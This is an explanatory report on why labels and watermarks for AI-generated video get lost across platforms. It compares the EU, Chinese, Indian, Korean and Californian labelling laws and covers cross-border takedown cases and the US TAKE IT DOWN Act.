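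A video can lose its AI label within days when it is posted on another platform. On 26 September 2026, a TikTok account posted a video of a spinning aeroplane, which TikTok labelled "Contains AI-generated media". Two days later, an account on X posted the same scene with a Hindi caption saying everyone was stunned to see the plane go out of control. Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Airplane Spinning Wildly On Runway Accident* (2026) found no news reports of any such accident. Workers in the video seem to disappear under the aircraft and come out unharmed.

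The TikTok caption had also treated the scene as real. It described heavy rain and asked how airports could keep their workers safe, so the notice was the only sign to viewers there that nothing had happened. X's software translated the Hindi caption into English for Lead Stories' reporter, so the claim could reach people who don't read Hindi, but the X post had no notice.

The case is weaker evidence about marks inside the file. Lead Stories relied on the TikTok label, visible flaws and a Hive Moderation detector, which rated the video 73.1% likely to be AI-generated. It did not report a watermark check, so it is unclear whether the copy on X contained a readable mark. Nobody has established where the clip began, so the person who posted it on X may have taken it from somewhere other than the TikTok account.

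A SynthID watermark survived at least one upload to Facebook in a case that Full Fact examined in June 2026. The clips seemed to show members of the public giving their views on immigration to someone holding a microphone. Full Fact's *Videos of people giving their views on immigration are AI fakes* (2026) reports that fact-checkers could still read the watermark in the Facebook clips, which indicated that Google's AI tools had made them.

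The article doesn't mention an AI notice on the posts. If Facebook showed none, its software missed a mark that an outside organisation could read. Meta has its own watermark, and would also have to run Google's detector to recognise SynthID.

Checking has since become easier for individuals. On 7 October 2026 Google opened its SynthID Detector to everyone (Kohli, 2026, *We're making it easier to identify AI-generated content globally*). Google DeepMind's *Google SynthID* explains that the detector recognises content created or edited with AI from Google or its partners, and that Apple will join them soon. So a genuine photograph retouched with one of these tools could carry the same watermark as an invented scene.

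Google's public SynthID detector is meant for people who already doubt a clip. Rijo (2026), in *Google's SynthID Detector gains public access and covers 4 companies*, notes that Google doesn't allow bulk queries, so a platform could not use the site to check every upload. OpenAI offers developers a verification service to build into their own software, but it recognises only OpenAI's marks.

### One clip through three uploads

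Suppose someone in Vietnam makes a video of a flooded airport with a tool that adds Content Credentials, an invisible watermark and a logo, and uploads it to platform A. A second person downloads it, crops it to fit a phone screen and posts it on platform B with a Hindi caption. A third person records the video from platform B, adds Spanish subtitles and uploads it to platform C. Platforms A and B read only metadata, while C also scans for the watermark.

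| Step | Metadata | Invisible watermark | Logo | Platform label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool makes the clip | Present | Present | Present | None yet |
| Upload to A | A reads it, then drops it | Present, but A doesn't look for it | Present | A shows one |
| Download and crop | Gone | Present, weaker | Gone | Stays on A |
| Upload to B | Gone | Present, but B doesn't look for it | Gone | None |
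| Screen recording | Gone | Present, weaker | Gone | None to capture |
| Upload to C | Gone | C reads it | Gone | C shows one |

Viewers in India see no label, while viewers of the Spanish version do, although the Spanish copy has been through more changes. Once platform A drops the metadata, no later platform can read it from the file, however good its software is. Each upload gives another chance to detect the watermark, so C can find it even though B never checked.

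The chance shrinks as the signal weakens. Suppose that the watermark is a string of 40 bits, each 0 or 1, and that the detector declares a match if at least 34 of them are correct. In an unmarked video each bit would be right by luck half the time, so about 20 would match, and 34 or more would match in only about 4 of every million videos. Suppose also that every upload, with the handling before it, flips each bit with a probability of 5%. After n uploads the expected share of wrong bits is

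share wrong = (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 2

The share of watermark bits that are wrong is 5% after one upload, 9.5% after two and 13.6% after three. It is a little under 15% after three because some bits flip back. If errors fall on bits independently, the detector finds the watermark 99.7% of the time after one upload, 92% after two and 71% after three.

The company that runs the detector could accept 30 correct bits instead of 34. That would raise the detection rate after three uploads from 71% to 98.5%, but about 1,100 of every million unmarked videos would then match by chance. A platform that receives millions of genuine clips a day would wrongly label thousands of them as AI-generated. Real systems use longer or more elaborate signals, and these numbers aren't measurements of SynthID. But any system that has to find a weakened signal has the same trade-off, which is why a cautious detector misses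 some marked clips.

If the watermark's bits encode an identifier, platform C can also use that identifier to look up the lost record in a database that the tool's maker keeps. The lookup does not automatically restore the metadata to the file, and it works only while the maker keeps the database and lets platform C search it.

### Whether labels can work across platforms

*Why AI-Generated Content Labeling Mandates Fall Short* (2024), a report from the technology policy think tank Center for Data Innovation, argued that compulsory labels on AI-generated content would do little about disinformation, deepfakes or intellectual property violations. It proposed voluntary labels for all online content, whether people or software made it, through standards such as C2PA.

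That proposal has a clear advantage over AI labels because it could help with genuine photographs that have false captions, which the Community Notes studies found to be most of the misleading pictures on X. A signed record from the camera might show, for example, that a supposed picture of this week's flood is five years old. But the record would also be metadata, which all eight platforms in the Post's test removed from the file. Voluntary credentials for all content therefore need the same change in platforms' behaviour as AI labels do.

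A second objection is that labels may mislead people about the clips that lack them. Ziv (2026), in *Why AI Watermarks and Detectors Could Backfire*, warned that these tools may create false confidence in content marked as genuine. Similarly, people who learn to expect labels on AI-generated clips may take a missing label as a sign that a clip is real. This risk grows as labels become more effective, and there is some evidence that they work. The Washington Post cites research by Arosha Bandara of the Open University and Dilrukshi Gamage of the University of Colombo, who found that labels effectively informed people that content was fake. Instagram left 90 of the 105 AI-generated images in the March audit unlabelled, so viewers who took a missing label as a sign of authenticity would have been wrong about those 90.

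Supporters of marking reply that no single mark has to survive everything. Fritz recommends that makers of AI tools add both a signed record and an invisible watermark. The record is detailed and very hard to forge, but re-encoding breaks it. The watermark holds less information but usually survives a screenshot. He also recommends that platforms keep the records they receive and scan for a watermark when a record is missing. A platform that finds a watermark in a file without a record could label the post or send it to a reviewer. OpenAI also argued for using both kinds of mark when it adopted SynthID alongside Content Credentials. IPTC suggests that every tool write both the signed record and the plain field, so that a platform that reads only one of them still finds a mark.

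Using several kinds of mark together addresses the problem of marks getting lost as a clip spreads. It would probably have helped with the volcano clip, whose maker openly described it as AI-made, because the people who copied it may not have meant to remove any marks. In March, including both the signed record and the plain field could have raised LinkedIn's and Pinterest's scores without any change to their software, provided the tools wrote both in versions the platforms could read.

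The EBU found that most companies' checkers recognise only their own watermarks. Google's system now covers four companies, Meta has Content Seal, and TikTok's checker looks for content from tools made by its owner, ByteDance. A platform that wanted to catch all of these would have to run several detectors on each upload, and every new generator could add another. Fritz suggests a register, held by a trusted body, where companies would deposit their detection methods for platforms and the police to consult. He warns that attackers can more easily study a method that many people can use, but that outsiders cannot check a secret one.

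Layering doesn't help if the tool never added a mark. Some unmarked clips come from older generators, and others from software that people run on their own computers, where they can skip the marking step. OpenAI cautions that a file could still come from its own tools even if its checker finds no signal. Without a mark, a platform has to rely on a detector. Fritz reports that many detectors reach 80% to 99% accuracy when the test material resembles their training data and do worse on output from new generators.

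Fingerprints can fill part of this gap because they need no mark in the file. Once a platform knows that a clip is AI-generated, it can compute the clip's fingerprint and label later copies, including those that have lost their metadata. In February 2024 the Oversight Board made a similar recommendation to Meta. According to Meta, the Board wanted the label attached to the media itself and applied to all identical copies on the company's platforms. Inside one company this mainly requires matching software, but a copy with subtitles or a new crop needs a soft fingerprint because it is no longer identical.

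Matching fingerprints between companies requires an agreement. For X to recognise the aeroplane clip, TikTok would have had to put the clip's fingerprint in a database that X could search, and X would have had to search it when the Hindi post went up two days later. X would also have had to trust TikTok's judgement that the clip was AI-generated, because a wrong label in a shared database would spread to every platform that used it.

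## Which country's labelling law applies to a clip

Whether anyone has to label a clip as AI-generated depends on which country's law applies. A *connecting fact* is a link to a territory that makes its law apply. For AI-generated content, it can be the place where a company offers the tool, where someone uses the tool's output, where a platform operates or where a viewer is. A clip can have several connecting facts. If someone in Vietnam makes a flood video with a Californian company's tool and people in Marseille watch it on an American platform, Vietnamese, Californian and European rules may all apply, each to a different person or company. Someone else who re-uploads the video may have no duty under any of these rules.

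### Where five laws apply

The EU's AI Act has the broadest scope on paper. Under Article 2, it applies to companies that put AI systems on the EU market, wherever they are based, and to organisations and professionals in the EU that use such systems. It also covers providers and professional users outside the EU when the output "is used in the Union".

Article 50 of the EU AI Act requires providers of systems that generate images, video, audio or text to mark the output in a machine-readable format, so that software can recognise it as artificial. Anyone who uses a system to make a deepfake must disclose that it is artificial, unless the use is purely personal and non-professional. The act defines a deepfake as an image, audio recording or video that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. Evident satire and fiction need only an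 unobtrusive disclosure.

These duties began to apply on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the act in July, gave providers until 2 December 2026 to start marking output from systems already on the market. So for four months, older tools could lawfully produce unmarked video in Europe, but professionals who used them to make a deepfake already had to disclose it.

A voluntary Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content sets out how companies can comply with Article 50. Its second draft, from March 2026, combined signed metadata with an invisible watermark, the same pairing that Fritz recommended. Meta has agreed to sign. Writing as Meta's head of public policy in Europe, Reinisch warned in *Meta is Signing the EU AI Act Code of Practice* against "a growing array of different labels" that could overwhelm people. A company that does not sign must still comply with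 Article 50 and show in some other way that it does.

The AI Act does not require platforms to label their users' posts. A separate EU law, the Digital Services Act, requires very large platforms to reduce serious risks and lists prominently marking deepfakes as one way to do so. Regulators can use this to press a platform on labelling, but it does not require the platform to label each clip.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, place duties on AI services, users and platforms. They apply to online services covered by earlier rules on generative AI, which concern services offered to the public in mainland China. Services that generate content must add a visible label to content that could confuse people, and a hidden label with the provider's name or code to the file's metadata. Users who publish AI-generated content must declare it. Platforms must check the metadata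 and mark content as AI-generated if the metadata identifies it as such, as possibly AI-generated if only the uploader has declared it, and as suspected AI-generated if the platform finds other signs. The measures also forbid anyone to maliciously remove or forge a label.

An amendment to India's rules for online intermediaries took effect on 20 February 2026. It covers sound and pictures that seem real and that people would probably take for a real person or event. Services that let people create such content must label it prominently and, where feasible, embed permanent metadata. Social media platforms with at least five million registered users in India must also ask uploaders to declare such content, use technical measures to check the declarations, and display a label. These extra duties depend on the platform's user base in India, wherever the company or the uploader is.

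South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, covers conduct abroad that affects the country's market or users. Businesses that develop AI or offer products and services based on it must indicate that output comes from generative AI, and must clearly notify people when sound, images or video are hard to tell from reality. Someone who only uses a tool to make a clip is a user under the act and has no labelling duty.

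California passed its AI Transparency Act in 2024 and has amended it three times since. California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 853* (2025) delayed the start from 1 January to 2 August 2026, when Article 50 also began to apply. It also added duties that start later for large platforms, sites that host AI models and camera makers. On 30 September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills, one mainly about toolmakers and the other about platforms. CalMatters, a Californian news organisation, publishes both texts.

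Senate Bill 1000, the bill on toolmakers, took effect immediately. The text that CalMatters (2026) published applies to anyone who produces a generative system that is "publicly accessible within the geographic boundaries of the state". The earlier act applied only to systems with more than a million monthly users. The provider must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio that gives the provider's name, the system's version, the time, a unique identifier and whether the system created or altered the content. It must also offer a free tool for checking files.

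*California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026), a note by the American law firm Morrison Foerster, explains that Senate Bill 1000 also ended, after only eight weeks, a duty to offer users an optional visible label. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026), published when the act took effect in August, notes that only public authorities can sue over violations and that each day counts as a separate violation, with a $5,000 penalty.

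California's Assembly Bill 2713 rewrote platform duties that start on 1 January 2027. Under the text from CalMatters (2026), a large platform must check the content it distributes for provenance data, show users whether that data identifies the content as AI-generated, and let them inspect it. It must not knowingly strip such data, as far as that is technically feasible. A large platform is one that had more than two million monthly users in the past year, and the definition does not specify where those users must be. California's courts generally presume that a state law does not apply to conduct outside the state, so the safest reading is that the display duty protects viewers in California.

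| Law | Connecting fact | Who has to act | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Tool on the EU market, professional user in the EU, or output used in the EU | Tool providers and professional users | Hidden marks; disclosure of deepfakes |
| China's labelling measures | Service offered to the public in mainland China | Tool providers, platforms and uploaders | Visible and hidden labels; declarations; platform notices |
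| India's IT Rules | Service to users in India | Tool services, large platforms and uploaders | Visible labels and metadata; declarations and checks |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Effect on the Korean market or users | AI businesses | Notice that output is AI-generated |
| California's AI Transparency Act | Tool accessible in California; large platform | Tool providers now, platforms from January 2027 | Hidden marks and a checking tool; display of marks |

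### The human pyramid on Facebook

On 4 October 2026 the Facebook account @TheHumanPyramid posted a video of gymnasts in an arena forming a tall pyramid in ten seconds. The real record, a ten-tier pyramid built in 2025, took more than three minutes. In the video, some gymnasts have no nose, some hands have no fingers, and people appear from nowhere in the middle of the pyramid.

Lead Stories' *FAKE Video Shows Gymnasts Forming Very Tall Human Pyramid In 10 Seconds* (2026) reports that Facebook showed an "AI content" label on the video only to viewers in certain regions. The article includes a screenshot of the label as seen in California and cites a report by the television station KTXL that a law enacted in 2026 requires the label there.

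The law does not support that explanation. Of the two bills enacted in 2026, the one already in force covers toolmakers, and it removed the only provision on visible labels. The one covering platforms would not take effect for another three months. KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, also reported that platforms must show users the stored information starting on 1 January 2027.

Meta makes AI tools as well as running Facebook, so it already had duties as a toolmaker in October, but these concerned hidden marks and a checking tool. Even the optional visible label of August and September would have been part of the picture, so every viewer would have seen it, not only those in California. *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1*, from the office of Senator Josh Becker, who wrote the act, told the public to expect social media to "look much the same" at first,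 with the change happening beneath the surface.

News coverage helps explain the misunderstanding. Piedmont Exedra's *California begins enforcing new transparency rules for AI-generated online content* (2026), a local news report, described the act as "requiring notification about content created by generative artificial intelligence", which many readers would take to mean a notice on the post.

Meta's own policy explains the label's wording better. According to Meta's help page on identifying AI content, posts made with its own AI tools may get the label "AI content", while posts made with other companies' tools get "AI info". The pyramid video may therefore have come from a Meta tool, though the label alone can't prove it. The policy would not explain why the label depended on the viewer's location, because the page does not mention differences by location.

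Meta may have been testing in California the display that it will need there in January. If so, the law led to the label but did not yet require it in October. But the evidence that location mattered is thin. Lead Stories does not say where it took its other screenshot, which shows how the post looked in general. The two image files carry the times 11.01 and 1.46 p.m., so Facebook might have added the label in between. The app, the browser or the viewer's account could also have made a difference. Settling this would require opening the same post at the same moment from several places, with the same kind of device and account.

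### A tool on a private computer

Suppose a man in Pakistan downloads an AI video model, runs it on his own computer with the marking step switched off, and posts a fake video of a riot in Paris to a page with French followers. The AI Act might apply to him even though he has never been to Europe. If he earns money from the page, like the operator the Bureau of Investigative Journalism interviewed, his use is probably professional, and he would have to disclose that the video he made for viewers in France is a deepfake. If he posts as a hobby, he has no such duty. In either case, a French regulator would struggle to fine him.

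The company that released the model is easier to find. The AI Act's exemption for free and open-source AI does not cover Article 50, so the provider of an open tool on the EU market must also mark the tool's output. But this duty applies to providers of AI *systems*, meaning usable products, and a company that publishes only a model's numerical weights may argue that it has not provided one.

From January 2027, a website that lets California residents download generative systems may not knowingly offer one that lacks the hidden disclosure. Under Senate Bill 1000, a provider that knows an identifiable licensee has altered the system to break the rules has 72 hours to end the licence or send the licensee a notice. The licensee then has 96 hours to restore the marks or stop using the system, and to report which it did. Providers need not monitor what licensees do, however, and a company will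 rarely learn what someone in Pakistan has changed on a home computer. That person is not a provider under the act unless they offer their version to the public in California.

South Korea's act would not cover a private user who makes an AI-generated clip. The Chinese and Indian rules do not depend on how he made it. If he posts it on a platform with enough users in India, the platform must ask him to declare whether it is AI-generated and check his answer. If someone posts it on a Chinese platform, the platform must look for signs of AI even if the clip has no metadata. In both countries, if the uploader lies, whether the clip is labelled depends on detection software.

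### A foreign clip and a local uploader

Suppose a woman in Lyon finds the riot video on TikTok, downloads it and posts it on X with a French caption. She is in the EU, so regulators could easily reach her, but she is probably not bound by Article 50, because its disclosure duty applies to people who use an AI system and she has only copied a file. The volcano clip raised the same problem when strangers reused it as news footage, since a law aimed at makers and tools does not cover the people who supply the false claim.

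California's act also does not cover her counterpart in Los Angeles. The Governor of California's announcement of the new laws, *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026), lists a ban on "the deletion of a digital watermark". That ban, in Assembly Bill 2713, applies only to large platforms that act knowingly, not to a person who crops out a mark.

Under the Chinese measures, by contrast, a user who publishes AI-generated content has to declare it whether or not they made it. India's rule is similar, because the platform must ask the person who uploads the clip. This difference from the European law matters when clips cross borders, since a clip often reaches a new country through a re-upload. But uploaders can only declare what they know. Someone who believes the riot is real will honestly answer that the clip isn't AI-generated, and the platform will still have to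 check.

Under California's act, X's duty from January will depend on whether the uploaded file still has its provenance metadata. If TikTok has kept the metadata and the woman's Californian counterpart uploads an intact copy, X must show that the clip is AI-generated. If she uploads a screen recording, the metadata is gone and X may have nothing it is required to display.

### A label under another country's standard

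The clip of a burning car that some X and Instagram users took for real had a label on Douyin, where it started. Its uploader declared it AI-generated almost six months after China's labelling rules came into force.

China has a national standard for both visible and hidden labels. The visible notice in a video may appear only in the opening seconds, in which case trimming them removes it. The hidden label is a metadata field that identifies the service and records whether the content is, may be or is suspected to be AI-generated. Software that looks only for C2PA Content Credentials would miss it.

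If the clip were posted in 2027 with that field intact, California's law would not clearly require X to read it. The platform's duties cover only data that complies or works with "widely adopted specifications issued by an established standards-setting body". China's standards agency is established, and companies across the country use its format, but X could argue that the format is not widely adopted outside China. No court has needed to decide the question, because the duty has not begun.

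*California AI Transparency Act* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of Senate Bill 1000, describes the same problem inside California. In it, the bill's author warned that tools could lawfully add marks that platforms had no duty to read, so the information would never reach users. The bill therefore requires toolmakers to use marks that work with widely recognised industry standards. This solves the problem for tools covered by Californian law, but a Chinese tool that is not accessible in the state can keep using the Chinese format.

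European law is unclear about when a provider outside the EU must mark its output. The duty applies if the output "is used in the Union". If that covers every clip that a stranger copies into Europe, the provider of almost any tool in the world would have to comply. But the act's preamble presents the rule as a way to stop companies avoiding the law, and it refers to output *intended* for use in the Union. On that reading, the provider of the tool used to make the burning car clip has no duty under European law, because the clip first appeared in Mandarin on a Chinese service. India's rules take no account of the declaration on Douyin, so whoever posts the clip on a large platform there has to declare it again.

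### The case that national rules leak

Critics of national labelling rules can argue that such rules will always let unlabelled clips through. The argument has four premises:

1. Viewers see a notice only if somebody in the chain of maker, tool provider, uploader and platform causes one to appear.
2. A national law gives duties only to those who have its connecting fact.
3. A clip can pass through people and companies that have no duty and arrive without a mark.
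4. Once a clip has no mark, the last platform can recognise it only with detectors or a match to a known copy, and both miss many clips.

It follows that some viewers in a country with a labelling law will see AI-generated clips without a label, however well local companies comply.

All five laws apply only when some fact connects the clip to the country, but this requirement limits some of them less than it seems to. A rule about makers is easy to escape by making the clip elsewhere. A rule about platforms is harder to escape, because a platform that serves viewers in India necessarily does something there. The Indian and Chinese rules therefore miss clips mainly when the uploader wrongly says a clip is not AI-generated and the software fails to detect it. The European and Korean rules miss clips earlier, because a private person who re-uploads one has no duty under them.

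The argument proves only that some clips escape, not that most do. A simple model shows what determines the number. Leaving detectors aside, the share of AI-generated clips that a platform labels is

labelled share = m × s × r

where m is the share that starts with a mark, s the share of those whose mark survives until upload, and r the share of surviving marks that the platform reads. Suppose that 80% of clips start with a mark, 40% of the marks survive and the platform reads 90% of those. It would label 0.8 × 0.4 × 0.9, or about 29%. If every tool added a mark, the figure would rise to only 36%. If instead 80% of marks survived, it would rise to 58%. These numbers are invented, but they suggest why California's ban on stripping provenance data could matter more for clips from abroad than its decision to cover small toolmakers as well as large ones.

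Partly closing the gap could also increase false confidence in unlabelled clips, a risk the committee analysis mentions too. If local clips usually have labels and foreign ones don't, viewers may trust the clips the law didn't cover.

### Whether companies apply the strictest rule everywhere

A common argument is that large companies will follow the strictest law in every country because running several versions of a product costs more. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this pattern the Brussels effect, after the global influence of EU rules. It depends partly on the company being unable to divide its product cheaply by market. A website can divide its product by showing each visitor a different page, whereas a carmaker may prefer to build one engine for all countries.

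By that test, labels should be easier than hidden marks to vary by place. A platform can decide what to show each time someone opens a post, and it already estimates where viewers are in order to geoblock content. Showing a label only in California would take little extra work. A hidden mark can't vary with the viewer's location, because a tool has to add it when it makes the file, before anyone knows where the file will go. A toolmaker could leave the mark out for customers in countries with no marking rule, but their videos may end up in Europe or California a day later.

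If Lead Stories was right about the pyramid, the case counts against the reply, because Meta showed the same post with a label in one place and without it in another. California's law did not yet require the label, so Meta would have chosen to limit it by region, which would strengthen the evidence. If the label instead varied by time or device, the case is not evidence about location.

Other evidence from Meta points the other way. The company began labelling a wider range of images, video and audio in May 2024, after a recommendation from its Oversight Board and before any of the five laws applied. Facebook went further in December 2026. Hutchinson (2026), in *Facebook expands AI disclosures*, reports that it will stop recommending posts with realistic AI-generated visuals or sound if Meta detects AI and the creator has not disclosed it. The creator can regain eligibility by adding a label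 or asking for a review. Facebook will restrict the whole profile or page of someone who repeatedly fails to disclose. Hutchinson does not say that the policy is limited to particular countries.

A worldwide rule of this kind could apply to the foreign pages that posted fake scenes of British decline, even though none of the five laws covers Britain. But it is not clearly an example of the strictest law spreading to other countries. Meta decides what needs a label, and its help page exempts images from the disclosure requirement, although its software may label them anyway. India's rules, by contrast, cover realistic images as well as video. A company can have one policy for the world and still add a stricter one for a single country.

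The strictest rule is also hard to identify. China requires visible labels on some output, while California's legislature has just dropped its visible option and relies on hidden data that platforms will later display. A company could satisfy both by putting visible labels and hidden data in every file, but users in California would then see labels that legislators there had decided not to require, and the result might be the clutter that Reinisch warned about. If a rule seems too burdensome, a company can also keep its tool out of the country, but people may get round that, as many Europeans did with Sora 2.

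### What common standards can do

Shared technical standards are more likely than identical labels to spread one country's labelling practices to others. European law requires marks to be interoperable as far as is technically feasible, and California's law requires disclosures to comply or work with industry standards. One signed record containing the right information, combined with a durable watermark, could largely satisfy both, so a company has little reason to build separate versions. Meta says it works on provenance through C2PA, whose standard Google and OpenAI also use. If toolmakers adopt the same format for the Californian and European markets, clips made with their tools in countries without a labelling law will often carry the mark too.

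Platforms cannot always read provenance data, even in a shared format. In the March 2026 audit, Pinterest failed to read Google's version of C2PA. California's platform rule should give companies a strong reason to fix such gaps by January, at least for provenance data in a standard format.

Google's SynthID watermark is often the only mark left after a clip moves from one platform to another, but it is one company's technology, shared with partners, and may not count as a widely adopted specification from a standards body. If it doesn't, X can ignore it under Californian law, though another part of Assembly Bill 2713 might change that. The bill covers provenance data "embedded into, attached to, or otherwise associated with" content. If a watermark contains an identifier that leads to a standard record in a database, one could argue that the record is associated with the clip even when the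 file has lost its own copy. A platform might then have to look for the watermark. If the wording covers only records that the platform already has, the duty won't apply to most re-uploaded clips.

California's ban on stripping provenance data could have effects well beyond the state, because platforms usually process a video once and then send the resulting files to viewers everywhere. A platform that changes its processing to keep provenance data would probably keep it for users in France and India too, since making a separate copy of every video for California would be expensive. Someone in Lyon who downloads the file could then pass its provenance record on to the next platform. Platforms can still easily vary the on-screen label by location, so viewers in Lyon might see no label on a video that carries its complete provenance record.

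## Removal orders and makers who live abroad

A label leaves a clip online, which is little help to a woman whose face someone has put on a naked body. Authorities can go further by making a platform geoblock the post in one country or remove it for everyone, or by punishing the person who made or published it. They need power over the platform to have the post blocked or removed, but to punish someone they have to reach that person, who may live in a country where the clip is legal.

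| Act | Who can order it | What happens to copies |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding a post in one country | A court or regulator there | The post stays up abroad, where anyone can copy it |
| Removing it worldwide | A court, if its law allows this and the platform obeys | Copies on other platforms stay up |
| Punishing the maker or publisher | A criminal court that can get hold of the person | Copies stay up unless someone removes them separately |

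Platforms can also hide or remove a post under their own rules, without any order.

### The stabbing video in Australia

The fullest judicial discussion of blocking versus removing content concerns a genuine video. On 15 April 2024 an attacker stabbed Bishop Mar Mari Emmanuel during a sermon in New South Wales, and an 11-second clip of the attack spread online. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, received four complaints about posts on X, and staff then found more copies. The next day the Commissioner sent X a notice listing 65 posts and requiring "all reasonable steps" to remove them. The notice relied on Australia's classification rules, which apply to fictional works as well as real footage, so the same power could cover an AI-generated video of a stabbing.

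Some other companies deleted the video altogether. X agreed only to geoblock the 65 posts for users whose IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection, was Australian. Many Australians use a VPN, a service that routes their connection through another country, and could still watch. In *eSafety Commissioner v X Corp* (2024), Justice Kennett of the Federal Court of Australia agreed with the regulator that this did not count as removal. Under Australia's Online Safety Act, material is removed only when no user in Australia can reach it, and the judge took that to include people using VPNs. Only worldwide removal would fully achieve this.

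The judge nevertheless refused to extend a temporary order that made X hide the posts from everyone. The act requires only reasonable steps, and in the judge's view it was not reasonable to make a foreign company change what it showed to millions of people with no connection to Australia. Each country's government ordinarily decides what X may show there. Lawyers call this the *comity of nations*, the respect that states owe to each other's authority. The order would also have achieved little, because experts on American law for both sides agreed that no US court would enforce it, and people could still find the video on other platforms.

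The ruling was preliminary, and no court gave a final answer because the regulator dropped the case on 5 June 2024, according to the Federal Court of Australia's file. The ruling also interprets only one statute. The judge thought a notice could have worldwide effect only if Parliament clearly expressed that intention, so Parliament remains free to give notices that effect.

The notice identified posts by their web addresses, so it would not have covered a new upload of the same video. The regulator would have had to find the new post and act again. Informal requests may be quicker. In one of the proceedings that eSafety lists on its website, the judge was inclined to accept that the regulator may make requests with no immediate legal consequences. A platform that agrees to such a request can delete the post everywhere under its own rules, and no question of comity arises.

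### The insult on Facebook

The EU's highest court had already taken a broader view of copies in a case about text. A Facebook user shared an article about the Austrian Greens' refugee policy and added a comment that Austrian courts found defamatory to Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, who chaired the party's group in parliament. According to *Countries can order Facebook to take down content and restrict worldwide access*, a note by the Norwegian law firm Simonsen Vogt Wiig, Facebook disabled access to the comment only for users in Austria. She sought wider removal, and Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU court how far an order could go.

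EU law at the time barred member states from making a platform monitor everything its users post. The press release on the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment in Case C-18/18* (2019) explains what national courts may order despite that ban:

- A platform can have to remove content identical to what a court has found illegal, whoever posts it.
- It can also have to remove *equivalent* content. The message must be essentially unchanged and contain the elements that the order specifies. The platform must be able to recognise it without making its own legal assessment, so that software can do the work.
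- Either order can apply worldwide, "within the framework of the relevant international law".

The ruling permits such orders but does not require them, and it leaves national courts to decide what international law allows. It is therefore closer to the Australian decision than it first appears. The Australian judge also used international law to interpret a local statute, and concluded that the regulator's notice could not extend that far.

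The test for equivalent content works better for a written insult than for an AI-generated video. Suppose an Austrian court bans a fake clip of a minister taking a bribe. Fingerprinting would probably find copies, even with subtitles. But someone could generate the same scene again with a different room and suit, and the new clip wouldn't match the fingerprint. Software that transcribes and compares speech might catch the new clip if the accusation is spoken, but it would also catch a news report that quotes the accusation to refute it. A fact-check that shows the original clip also contains identical content, so an automatic filter could remove it unless the order makes an exception.

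### Who should decide what the world sees

Facebook called the ruling an attack on free speech, according to Statewatch's *EU states given right to police Facebook worldwide*. *Monitoring online content* (2019), an analysis by the international law firm Reed Smith, reports the objection that member states inclined to censor could use their courts to set speech standards for the whole world. If every country had this power, people everywhere could see only what no country forbids. For example, a joke about the Thai king, which is a crime in Thailand, could be removed in Norway.

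Critics also saw a contradiction with Google v CNIL, which the same court had decided a few days earlier. The court held there that EU law did not require Google to apply the "right to be forgotten", a right to have certain search results removed, outside the EU. The conflict is smaller than it looks, because the court also found that EU law did not forbid national authorities to order worldwide removal.

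The argument for worldwide removal is that blocking a post in one country may not protect the person harmed. The comment about Glawischnig-Piesczek was in German, and a block in Austria left it visible in Germany, where far more people could read it. A victim's relatives or future employer may also live abroad. And if a post stays up in one country, people can download it there and upload it again where it was blocked.

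The strength of the arguments for and against worldwide removal depends on the content. If nearly every country would forbid an image, one country's order to remove it everywhere takes little from people elsewhere. Fake sexual images of real people come close to this, so worldwide removal is easy to defend. Countries disagree much more about insults to politicians and false claims about a war, so the objection to one court deciding for everybody is serious in those cases.

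### The 48-hour rule in the United States

U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) makes it a crime to knowingly publish a sexual image of an identifiable person without their consent. The offence covers *digital forgeries*, which are images made with AI or other software and which a reasonable person could not distinguish from authentic ones. For an adult victim, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended or caused harm, and that the image is not a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison for images of adults and three for images of minors.

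Since 19 May 2026, the act has also required platforms to remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request from the person in it or someone acting for them. Within that time, platforms must make reasonable efforts to find and remove "any known identical copies".

Congress did not define "known" or "identical". If identical means having the same bytes, a copy that another user has cropped or saved from a screen recording falls outside the duty, and the victim must find it and send a new request. If it means looking the same, a platform needs soft fingerprints to find copies. Either way, each platform has to remove only the copies on its own service. A victim whose image is on four sites, in three altered versions on each, may have to send 12 requests. A new image generated from the same photograph is not a copy, although publishing it can be a separate crime.

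The platform duty covers websites and apps that serve the public and mainly host users' posts, as well as sites that regularly publish such images. A site does not need an American office to be covered. The Australian act measures removal by what people in Australia can see, but the American act has no such limit, so deleting the image for everyone is the natural way to comply. Being covered does not guarantee that American officials can make a foreign site do that.

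The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, enforces the platform duty. When it announced the start of enforcement, the agency said its chairman had written to companies including Alphabet, Meta, Reddit and Snapchat (FTC, 2026). The FTC also sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools, which turn a photograph of a clothed person into a nude, but none of the letters imposed a penalty.

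Critics think the duty will lead platforms to remove too much. Miers (2025), in *A Takedown of the Take It Down Act*, accepts that such images do serious harm, especially to women, but calls the act "a weapon of mass censorship". The act's wording gives this worry some support, because a platform that removes a lawful image in good faith is not liable, while one that wrongly keeps an image faces FTC enforcement. A platform with 48 hours to decide is safer deleting the image. For a victim, though, 48 hours is long enough for an image to spread widely. The Venezuelan copy of the crying-soldier video drew hundreds of thousands of views in that time.

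### The European ban on nudification tools

The EU's newest rule deals with the AI tool instead of the image. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* announced the start of the ban on 2 December 2026. According to Jarovsky's *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (2026), the rule forbids anyone to sell, put into service or use an AI system that makes realistic images, video or audio of a real person's intimate parts, or of that person in sexual activity, without their explicit consent. It also covers AI systems that make child sexual abuse material. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

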